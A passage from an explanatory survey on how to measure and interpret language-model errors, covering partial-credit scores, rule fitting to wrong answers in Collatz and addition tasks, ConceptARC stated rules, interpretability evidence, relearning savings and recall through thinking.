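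In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues sorted the input records to match the order of the output, and the two scores moved in opposite directions for Ministral 3 8B. The number of entirely correct outputs rose from 0 to 17 out of 24, but the share of values in the right place fell slightly, from 79.6% to 78.1%. Sorting had removed the errors from most of the outputs, while the remaining seven were very poor. Someone who needs complete files would call this a great improvement, but the share of correctly placed values alone would not show it.

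Models can also get the structure right and the content wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. So content isn't generally easier for models than structure. In Zhang and colleagues' task, the prompt supplied all the content.

Scores that compare strings tend to miss structural faults. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) describes a table to which a model wrongly added a column. The table scored 0.957 out of 1 on BLEU, but 0.566 on a score designed to compare table structure.

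Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated three parts in small transformers trained from scratch. Their training texts were strings of 50 symbols. Most of the symbols followed a statistical pattern, but each string also contained a "fact", a pair of special symbols that always belonged together. Ten templates determined the pattern and the two places where the fact went. The researchers then tested the models on familiar facts in templates where those facts had never appeared. For each completed string, they measured

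- whether the fact symbol was in the right place and ordinary symbols were everywhere else
- whether the only fact symbol was the correct partner
- how far the model's predictions for the ordinary symbols departed from the true pattern.

Models could fail to learn the statistical pattern while still learning where to put the fact, or the reverse. When the templates differed only in their statistical patterns, models learned where to put the fact however few templates each fact had appeared in. But if each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, the models' predictions of the pattern got worse with long training. When the templates differed only in where the fact went, the models learned the pattern easily but learned the positions slowly or not at all. A single score for the whole string would have shown a failure in both cases, but not which part had failed.

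Scores for parts need baselines as well. The position score is the average of two figures, one for the place where the fact belongs and one for all the other places. A model that never writes a fact symbol gets 0% for the first and 100% for the second, so its position score is 50%.

### Counting answers that follow an old rule

Another approach is to count how often a wrong answer is the right answer to a different question. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to change coloured shapes on a grid, for example by rotating them or moving them up. In one experiment, the models practised three operations and most ways of combining two of them, but never the combination of moving up and rotating. They were then tested on that combination.

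The researchers used four scores. Grid accuracy is exact match for the whole grid, per-pixel accuracy is the share of correct squares, and object accuracy leaves out the background. The fourth, which they call "stubbornness", is the share of outputs that would have been correct for some sequence of operations from the training. The same type of model gave these results in four training runs, which differed in how many examples it received and how often it repeated them:

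| Different training examples | Grid accuracy | Per-pixel accuracy | Object accuracy | Stubbornness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 91.6% | 29.3% | 11.8% |
| 250,000 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 46.2% | 16.6% |
| 500,000 | 0.0% | 92.6% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 91.6% | 29.8% | 73.3% |

The per-pixel scores are less impressive than they look because the baseline is high. Each grid had 400 squares and two objects of at most 36 squares each, so an empty grid would get at least 82% of the squares right. Object accuracy is a more realistic measure.

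The first and last runs have almost identical grid accuracy, per-pixel accuracy and object accuracy. But on nearly three-quarters of the grids, the last model's answer fitted a sequence it had practised, compared with about an eighth for the first model. The last model's errors are therefore mostly structured in the sense used here, and most of the first model's are not. Of the four scores, only stubbornness shows this difference, though it varied so much between runs that a single training run is weak evidence of how a type of model fails.

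Stubbornness is a form of rule fit in which the candidate rules come from the training, and the adder would score 100% on it. It has two weaknesses. The more sequences a model has practised, the more likely a wrong answer is to match one of them by accident. A stubborn answer can also be correct. In another experiment, the models had to carry out three moves in a row after practising only one or two. One model's grid accuracy was 17.8% and its stubbornness 88.8%. These total 106.6%, so at least 6.6% of its answers were both correct and stubborn. Answers can be both because different sequences sometimes have the same result. For example, moving a shape up, down and up again leaves it where a single move up would.

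### Wrong string, right meaning

An answer can also lose marks because of how it is written. COGS, a test of whether models can interpret new sentences, asks for a translation into a logical notation. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, give the example "The lion smiled". In COGS, the right answer is

lion(x_1); smile.agent(x_2, x_1).

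The numbers 1 and 2 match the places of "lion" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from 0. But the meaning is only that there is a lion and an event of smiling, and that the lion does the smiling. Any other two numbers would express this equally well.

On some parts of COGS, models scored close to zero. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argued that details of the notation with no bearing on meaning caused these failures. They converted the right answers into equivalent ones, such as

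lion(19); smile(10) AND agent(10, 19),

and also removed demands that had nothing to do with interpreting sentences. Even basic models then had some success. Because the models also trained on the new notation, the improvement came from a fairer task as well as fairer marking.

The new notation did not help everywhere. In one part of the test, the training sentences use phrases such as "on the table" only to describe the object, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The model then has to interpret sentences in which they describe the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Jabbar and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch, and its accuracy was 0.00 in the old notation and 0.01 in the new one. T5-base, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, scored 0.76 in the new notation.

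Jabbar and colleagues conclude that this part of the test is unfair to a model trained from scratch, because its training data don't show that such phrases can describe a subject. The adder's training data have the same kind of gap, since they never show what a non-zero thousands digit does. A better score can detect knowledge that a strict one misses, but it can't make up for missing evidence in the training data.

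### When partial credit makes little difference

EgoGears provides evidence that the choice of score sometimes matters much less. Besides exact scoring, Tan and colleagues gave partial credit equal to

number of options in both the answer and the key ÷ number of options in either.

Under partial credit, a model that chooses A, B and F when the correct options are B, C and F gets half a mark, because two options are in both sets and four are in at least one. Partial credit raised scores by a median of 9.2 points on questions about one video and 18.3 points on questions about several. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was at least 0.98 for both kinds of question.

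The main finding also held under partial credit. All 20 model set-ups that Tan and colleagues could compare did worse with several videos than with one, by an average of 22.5 points under exact scoring and 13.3 under partial credit. They conclude that their results don't depend on how strict the score is.

That conclusion is sound for rankings in this test, but it may not apply to others. Exact scores on questions about several videos ranged from 9.0% to 78.3%, and with gaps this large, most reasonable scoring methods would produce a similar order. The models also made mistakes on the same kind of task, whereas Smith and the adder fail in different ways, so their order depends on the score. Models with close scores in this test did sometimes change places. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning was 1.8 points ahead of Kimi-VL under exact scoring and 2.9 points behind under partial credit.

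Part of the rise in scores also comes from guessing. The prompt included the number of options to choose. If three of six options are correct, choosing three at random is exactly right 5% of the time but earns 36.5% partial credit on average. Tan and colleagues corrected exact scores for chance but not partial ones, so the higher figures don't necessarily show more understanding.

### The adder's score in each place

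The adder is a case where averages hide nearly everything of interest, so its score is best reported separately for each place. This is possible without running the model again, because its rule is known to hold for every pair of numbers below 10,000. Over all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, the results are:

| Place | Right digit | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Units, tens and hundreds | 100% | 10% (random digit) |
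| Thousands | 11.1% | 10% (random digit) |
| Ten-thousands | 39.5% | 60.5% (always 1) |

The adder is right in the thousands place only when the two thousands digits add up to 10, which happens for 9 of the 81 possible pairs. Corrected for random guessing, its score there is about 1%, compared with 100% in each of the three lower places. It always writes 0 in the ten-thousands place, which is right whenever the sum is below 10,000, but always writing 1 would be right more often.

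## Whether wrong and right answers come from the same computation

Separate scores for each digit place show where the adder's answers go wrong, but not how the model produces them. A model's wrong answers are evidence about how it gets others right if the same procedure produces both, but not if the model switches to something else on inputs it can't handle. The fullest evidence on this comes from the Charton and Narayanan study cited earlier, which found that most errors came from doing the right calculation with the wrong number of steps.

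### A calculation with two loops

The study uses the Collatz sequence, in which a rule turns each whole number into the next. The rule halves even numbers. It multiplies odd numbers by 3, adds 1 and halves the result. The sequence is famous for the conjecture that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

Charton and Narayanan trained transformers to carry out several of these steps at once. What they call a long Collatz step starts from an odd number n and has two loops:

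1. Multiply by 3, add 1 and halve, and repeat until the result is even. The number of repetitions is k.
2. Halve the result, and repeat until it is odd. The number of halvings is k′.

For n = 53, the first loop runs once and gives 80. The second runs four times, through 40, 20 and 10, and ends at 5. So k is 1, k′ is 4 and the answer is 5. In general, the answer is

((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

The hard part of using this formula is finding k and k′, which is easier in binary. The number of 1s at the end of n in binary is k, and Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits also determine k′.

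The experiment used 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, each trained on about 300 million examples. The starting numbers were random odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32 but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Bases divisible by a high power of 2 did best, because the last digits of a number in such a base determine its last binary digits.

Despite these differences, the models all learned the same classes of input in the same order. Each class contains the numbers that share a pair of loop lengths. Accuracy stayed level between jumps, rising from 25% to 37%, then to 55%, 71% and 81%, as the model learned new classes. The size of each jump depends on how common the new classes are. A fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵏ′ of odd numbers have loop lengths k and k′, so a model that has learned only the class with k = 1 and k′ = 1 scores 25%. Adding the class with k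 = 2 and k′ = 1 brings it to 37.5%. The models for bases 15 and 17 both scored 81%, and on 98% of 100,000 shared test numbers they were either both right or both wrong.

### The right arithmetic with the wrong loop length

When a number needed more halvings than a model had learned, the model usually did only as many as it had learned. The base-27 model could handle up to three halvings when k was 1. The number 53 needs four, so by this rule the model answers 10 instead of 5.

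For all numbers with k = 1 and at least three halvings, the model in effect used a single formula, (3n + 1)/16. For 37 this gives 112/16 = 7, which is right. For 53 it gives 160/16 = 10, which is wrong. This is the clearest sign in the study that right and wrong answers have a common source. The same rule predicts how the answer for 53 changes from one model to another:

| Base | Accuracy | Most halvings learned when k = 1 | Predicted answer for 53 |
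|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.8% | 1 | 40 |
| 19 | 55.9% | 2 | 20 |
| 27 | 71.4% | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 82.6% | 4 | 5 |

In base 27, 71.4% of the model's answers were right, and another 21.6% were the right answer multiplied by a power of two. The model could handle at most three halvings when k was 1, two when k was 2, and one when k was 3 or 4. Numbers beyond these limits produced 99.9% of the power-of-two errors, and the model made this kind of error on 99% of those numbers.

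The rule works less well when the first loop is too long. The models then usually ran the first loop as many times as they had learned and halved once, which accounts for 80% to 95% of the remaining errors, depending on the base. This is only loosely the right calculation, because a number that has not finished the first loop is still odd, so half of it isn't a whole number and the model can only write a number close to it.

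The fit also depends on the base. The right answer is always odd, and in an even base a number is odd exactly when its last digit is. The models for even bases learned this and nearly always ended their answers with an odd digit, even when their mistake should have produced an even number. In base 26, only 3% of errors were off by a factor that was an exact power of two, compared with about 75% in base 27. Another 56% of the base 26 errors were very close to a power of two times the right answer. Including answers that had also lost a final digit or two raises the share the rule explains to 81%. The claim that almost all errors follow the rule therefore depends on counting approximate matches.

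The best models fail differently. In base 24, the model got only 243 of 100,000 answers wrong, and 84% of those were within 1% of the right answer. Typically the first and last digits were right and some in the middle were wrong. Omitting a halving would double the answer, so it can't explain these near misses.

All of these failures fall on rare classes within the training distribution, but a rare class can still have millions of examples. One odd number in 32 has the same loop lengths as 53, so the base-27 model had trained on roughly nine million such numbers and still got them wrong. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in the training data, models with odd bases scored close to zero, and those with even bases did no better overall.

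### Fitting a rule to the errors

Charton and Narayanan found these patterns without looking inside the models. They divided each wrong answer by the right one and looked at which ratios were common. Ratios of 2, 4 and 8 suggested missing halvings, and a factor of 2/3 suggested a missing round of the first loop. Their method can be applied to other tasks:

1. Compare the wrong answers with the right ones, using a measure that suits the task, such as a ratio or a difference.
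2. Propose a rule that would produce both the right and the wrong answers, and use some of the outputs to set any adjustable numbers in it.
3. Use the rule to predict the model's exact answers to other inputs, including those it gets wrong.
4. Count how many predictions are correct, and compare this with the score of a simpler rule.

In the Collatz task, the adjustable numbers are the limits on the loops. Suppose the answer for 53 suggests a limit of three halvings. For 213, the first loop gives 320, and halving that six times gives the right answer, 5. The rule predicts that the model will stop after three halvings and answer 40.

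Testing whether a rule predicts new errors guards against a rule that just adds a separate exception for each past mistake. Such a rule is not a serious worry for the base-27 model, because four limits account for more than 90,000 answers.

A rule that predicts all of a model's answers doesn't show how the model computes them. When Charton and Narayanan trained new models to give only the loop lengths, those with odd bases learned only to answer 1 and 1 every time, so a Collatz model may not work out the loop lengths first and then do the arithmetic. Models also failed to learn to convert numbers from an odd base to binary. Yet the odd-base models in the main experiment sorted numbers by their binary endings, which Charton and Narayanan call a mystery.

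### Good predictions without the law

A model can also give excellent answers without having the rule that a researcher would expect to be behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted their next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the data the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

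The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force. They then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions, and repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none of them resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

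Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks rather than a single physical law. The evidence is good but has two weaknesses. First, a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass, so the positions alone may not have contained enough information to work out the force. This gap wouldn't explain, though, why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the positions do show. Second, the force test involves further training, which changes the model. The test measures what the model readily learns next, which may differ from what it computed when predicting the orbits.

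Their experiments with the board game Othello produced a more informative kind of error. They took a model that had learned to predict moves and trained it to write out the position on the board. When the model got the board wrong, the board it wrote often still had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently kept the features of the board that it needed for predicting moves and lost others, so its errors show what it had learned from the earlier training.

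### Right grids with the wrong rule

Language models can state a rule as well as give an answer, so researchers can check whether the two agree. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked three models, which newer ones have since replaced, for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They then judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended, a different one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them.

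When the models received the grids as text and could run computer code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people had scored in an earlier study. The rules were less impressive:

| Model | Right grids without the intended rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule | Wrong grids with another rule that fitted the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.2% | 9.4% | 52.1% |
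| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 29.6% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 5.8% | 25.3% |

People gave a rule other than the intended one for about 7% of the grids they got right, although the researchers couldn't classify the rules for a further 19%.

In one puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often and take the one with the second-smallest code number, although the code numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours. The rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, using the code numbers to break ties, and remove the first two. This rule also fitted every example but gave the wrong grid.

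The last column of the table is good evidence that a model can learn a different rule. More than half of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that fitted every example o3 was given. Someone who saw only the wrong grid might conclude that o3 had found no pattern.

The figures for wrong grids with the intended rule need care because some of Claude's "wrong" grids were correct but in the wrong format. Accepting other formats raises its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%. The pattern of finding the rule but failing at a different stage is clearer in the test where the models received the puzzles as images. There, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. In about half of the cases, it made errors that seemed to come from misreading the image, such as getting the grid size wrong.

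Beger and colleagues found that the rule a model stated matched its grid in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was right. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to the model's answer, but it is also an output, and the model could have produced both the rule and the grid from something it didn't put into words. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. So a model may have no single rule for a puzzle, and one answer is weak evidence of how it will handle the next puzzle.

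Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made this easier to measure in *ConceptARC at Scale* by creating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23%. Given its overall accuracy of 63.5%, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles if its successes had been independent. So it seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles, but on most it got some grids right and others wrong, even though they all followed the same rule.

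### Evidence from inside the network

Mondorf and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the activity inside the network, which they recorded just after the models had read a puzzle's examples. They compared the activity for puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with the activity for puzzles that involved different ones. In Qwen3.5-27B, the activity was more alike for two puzzles with the same operation than for two with different operations 73.4% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Allowing for how similar the grids looked lowered this only to 71.6%. The model therefore seems to represent the kind of change a puzzle requires. But Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

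Researchers can test whether a model uses some part of its internal activity by altering that part and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied this test to four language models, including Llama3-8B, on short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced or switched off individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, to find which ones affected the answers. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for the model to do arithmetic well.

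Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. No single neuron determined the answer, but the small effects of many neurons together usually made the right number the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a method like column addition.

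They then compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had slightly more of the relevant neurons on average, so a lack of those neurons doesn't seem to explain the errors. On those sums, though, the neurons together supported the right answer less strongly. The right and wrong answers therefore seem to come from the same mechanism, which sometimes isn't strong enough. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison was small and the difference in strength was slight. It also gives only limited support to the view that errors are evidence of learning, because the shared mechanism is a collection of rules of thumb, not a general method of arithmetic.

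An older result suggests that a model can also give wrong answers despite having much of a general method, because something else interferes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned addition modulo a fixed number P. Such a network can memorise its training examples early, do badly on new sums for a long time, and then improve suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

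As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add two numbers by combining their rotations. A number a becomes an angle of 2πfa/P, where f is a whole number. Adding P to a number turns the angle through f full circles and leaves it where it was, just as adding P leaves the remainder unchanged. To combine two angles x and y, the network uses identities such as

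cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had at any point in training. Two of their measures are the network's error when they keep only the part of the computation that uses these rotations, and its error when they remove that part.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises what these measures showed. The network built the components of the general method before its accuracy on new sums suddenly improved. Until then, the memorised solution interfered with the general one, and accuracy improved as the network removed the memorised solution. For part of its training, then, the network got new sums wrong while already having much of the right method. This is a stronger case of hidden knowledge than an orderly error, and accuracy on new sums would not have revealed it.

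But the same right answers can come from different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. A researcher who finds a mechanism in one network can't assume that another network with the same scores uses it.

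### Reversing what the model has learned

We can sometimes tell which of two possible computations a network uses, without looking at its internals, by testing it on inputs where the two give different answers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, designed such a test for small transformers trained from scratch.

Each prompt gave the models three words that followed one of two patterns, then two more words, and the models had to add a third. In the pattern ABA, the last word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. For example, "cup hat hat" follows ABB, so the correct word after "pen sky" is "sky".

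In the most biased version of the training data, half of the words appeared only in position A and the other half only in position B. Suppose "cup" and "pen" are A-words and "hat" and "sky" are B-words. A model can then succeed without comparing words. If the third word is a B-word, the pattern must be ABB, so the model repeats the second of the two new words.

At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two groups. The input might be "hat cup cup" followed by "sky pen", and the right answer is "pen". A model that compares the words will still answer "pen", because the last two words of "hat cup cup" match. A model that uses the shortcut will classify the pattern as ABA, because "cup" was an A-word in training, and answer "sky". This wrong answer comes from the same computation that gave the right answers in training.

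All the models scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions, however biased their training data. But on the reversed questions, models with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed if they had trained on the most biased data. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias.

Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models. They calculated the average internal activity at the third word for each pattern and swapped one average for the other without changing the words. If the model represents the pattern there, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. The answer switched in 98% of cases after unbiased training and almost never after the most biased training. A failed swap could mean that the model stores the pattern in some other form, but the results on the reversed questions also suggest that the most biased models had not learned the rule.

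With a vocabulary of 50 words, the standard model reached 95% accuracy before the swap had any effect on its answers. The swap began to work only after about six and a half times as much training. So a model can give right answers by one computation early in training and by another later.

A model's right and wrong answers can come from the same computation even if the model hasn't learned the intended rule. The biased models' right and wrong answers both came from a shortcut. The base-27 Collatz model's answers also share a computation, but that one includes most of the correct arithmetic. Arguing that a model has learned therefore requires showing both that its answers share a computation and how much of the intended rule that computation contains.

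### One formula for all of the adder's answers

The three-digit adder is a simple case for rule fitting, because two sums are enough to choose between the rules discussed earlier:

| Candidate rule | 349 + 705 | 1,349 + 2,705 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1,054 | 4,054 |
| (a + b) mod 1000 | 54 | 54 |
| Addition if both numbers are below 1,000, otherwise 5 | 1,054 | 5 |
| (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000) | 1,054 | 1,054 |
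| The adder's actual answer | 1,054 | 1,054 |

The adder's right answer to 349 + 705 rules out only one candidate rule, (a + b) mod 1000. Its wrong answer to 1,349 + 2,705 rules out every candidate rule except the last, which has no numbers left to adjust and fits every pair of numbers below 10,000. The Collatz rule needs several limits and some tolerance for rounding, and it still misses some errors.

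So one formula covers all of the adder's answers, and the nearly unchanged probabilities mentioned earlier suggest that one computation produces them.

A more direct test would be to find the part of the network that carries a 1 into the thousands place and switch it off. If the adder uses the same computation for both sums, its right answer to 349 + 705 and its wrong answer to 1,349 + 2,705 should both fall from 1,054 to 54. If only the first answer changed, the adder would have a separate way of handling longer numbers.

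## Whether near misses become right answers with more training

Training a model further is another way to find out why it gave a wrong answer. If a near miss reflects knowledge of the right rule, the model already has part of what it needs and should learn the new kind of input from fewer examples than a model that starts from scratch. The letter-puzzle models described earlier seemed to do this when they learned a new pair of operations from a few examples. But whether that number is small depends on how many examples another model would need.

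### Counting the examples saved

Choose a target, such as 90% exact match on four-digit sums. Let n₀ be the number of new examples that an untrained model needs to reach it, and n₁ the number that a model with earlier training needs. The relearning saving is

saving = 1 − n₁/n₀.

If the untrained model needs 10,000 examples and the previously trained model needs 500, the saving is 95%. A saving of 0 means the earlier training made no difference, and a negative saving means it increased the number of examples needed.

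Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the same thing for language models learning to write Python, a programming language. They trained some models only on Python and others on ordinary text first. For each model that had started with text, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the text. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it closely followed

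D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python the model was trained on after the text, N is its number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters that receives 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β about 774, so D_T is about 142 million characters. The text had the same effect as adding about 475 times as much Python as the model received. With n₁ = D_F and n₀ = D_F + D_T, the saving is 99.8%. Hernandez and colleagues' graph for this model shows a ratio of about 1,000, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here.

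The ratio falls as the new data grow. With 3 million characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T only about 50% larger, so the ratio drops from 475 to about 72. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula,

loss = (G + A p^(−a)) f^(−b) + E,

where p stands for the amount of earlier training, f for the amount of new data, and the other letters for constants. Under this formula, earlier training multiplies the value of the new data by the same factor however much there is. Since the two formulas disagree on this point, a saving measured at one amount of data may not hold at another.

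Earlier training can also do harm. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models on very large amounts of Python, the models that had first been trained on text ended up worse than those that had not. The team calls this ossification and suggests that the text left the models in a state from which they had trouble recovering, though it did little tuning to help them recover.

They also considered whether the text already contained some Python. Before any Python training, the larger models performed as would be expected from an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text, so they added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python had explained the whole effect, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the amount rose 4.5 times. So most of the benefit came from the text itself. It could still have come from many kinds of knowledge, because Python programs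 contain English comments and names.

### A few long numbers among the short ones

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits, and wanted them to multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones. Without any long examples in training, the models got nothing right even at six digits.

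The model could learn long multiplications through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, but it needed about 1,000 long examples and afterwards could no longer do short multiplications. A second remedy, called priming, included a few long examples in the training data from the start. With 50 long examples among 5,000 short ones, the model reached almost 100% accuracy on both lengths. With fewer than 25 long examples, priming failed.

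Fifty examples is a tiny share of the possible 35-digit numbers, so the short multiplications must have helped. But the model went through those 50 examples about 1,500 times before it succeeded, so the short multiplications reduced the number of distinct long examples it needed more than they reduced training time. The number of long examples needed also grew with the number of short ones, from 30 with 1,000 short examples to 100 with 100,000. This is some evidence against the idea that a better grasp of short multiplication makes long multiplication easier to learn, although the long examples also made up a much smaller share of the larger set.

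The models also learned less than their scores suggest. A model primed with 35-digit numbers could multiply those but not numbers of any other new length, and one primed only with even lengths failed on the odd lengths between them. Someone who had learned long multiplication from a few examples would not have this problem. When Jelassi and colleagues primed a model with 500 examples spread over every length from 6 to 35, it got more than 95% right at each length.

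None of this directly tests near misses. With priming, the long examples are in the training data from the start, so the model never makes near misses and then corrects them. Jelassi and colleagues looked closely at wrong answers only for addition, where the models did not need priming.

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 16 digits, together with related tasks of up to 32 digits. In one version, the related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. The model could then often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, while a model trained only on the sums failed on sums just beyond 16 digits.

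Their control is a good example for other studies. Seeing longer inputs might have been enough to produce the benefit, so they replaced the related tasks with one in which the model copied the first number. The input looked the same but the benefit disappeared, so it depended on what the model had to do with the long numbers. The benefit was also unreliable. When they trained models on the same data from five random starting points, some succeeded on the longer sums and others did not.

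### Answers that appear after thinking

Retraining changes the model, so a model that then answers correctly may have learned the answer during the test. Letting a language model write out its thoughts before answering avoids this problem, because its parameters stay the same.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used this approach to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't produce. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 language models. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of these. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first show, but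 not which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled. Thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not stored.

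The second figure is the control. If thinking mainly helped models to guess or to work out answers from other facts, it should have helped with both groups. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model might find it harder to work out a fact it hasn't stored, because it may also lack the related facts. For the strongest models, the control also covers only about 40 to 110 facts (2% to 5% of 2,150). The difference is still large, and the multiple-choice results support the same conclusion, since reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models only had to recognise the answer.

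*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons thinking helps models recall simple facts. The extra text gives the model more computation, whatever its content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

This is strong evidence that a model can have usable knowledge even when it answers wrongly, but weaker evidence about near misses, because Calderon and colleagues did not measure how close the wrong answers were. Naming another Manchester band and naming a football club both count as wrong, and nobody checked whether thinking corrected the first kind of error more often.

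Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented categories and properties to control what it knew. They then rewarded it for reaching correct answers by thinking. Afterwards it could often combine facts it had learned separately, such as concluding that dogs are warm-blooded from the equivalents of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". It could also do this with a second set of invented facts that it had not practised thinking about, so it had not just memorised the conclusions.

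Reversing a single fact remained difficult. The model had been trained to describe fictional celebrities given their names, and then had to name the celebrity given a description. Without thinking, it failed even with 16 attempts. With thinking, it sometimes succeeded by listing names it remembered, recalling each person's description and comparing it with the one in the question. It did much better when the training texts were in the prompt.

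In the successful attempts, the model found the name by searching, and it used the facts it had learned only in their original direction. It had enough knowledge to answer the question without having the reversed fact, so a recovered answer doesn't prove that a model has learned that fact.

### Better mistakes on familiar images

If near misses reflect knowledge, models whose mistakes are closer to the truth should also do better on unfamiliar inputs. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, tested this on 75 models that identify the object in a photograph. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from five other collections with the same kinds of object.

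They measured how bad a mistake was by using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. If y is the right class and y′ is the model's answer, the distance is

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA of y and y′),

where f is larger for more specific categories. For a simple version, let f be the number of steps down from the top of a tree that runs from object to animal to mammal to cat. The value for "cat" is 3. If the model calls a cat a dog, the lowest common ancestor is "mammal", with a value of 2, so the distance is 1. If it calls the cat a car, the ancestor is "object", with a value of 0, and the distance is 3. Shi and colleagues used a measure of how much information each category carries instead of counting steps. They averaged the distance over a model's wrong answers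 only, so a model doesn't get a better score just by being right more often.

The table compares two ways of predicting a model's accuracy on each unfamiliar collection from its results on ImageNet. The figures are R² values across the 75 models, and higher is better:

| Unfamiliar images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Distance of mistakes on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs much like the originals) | 0.96 | 0.34 |
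| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.02 | 0.78 |
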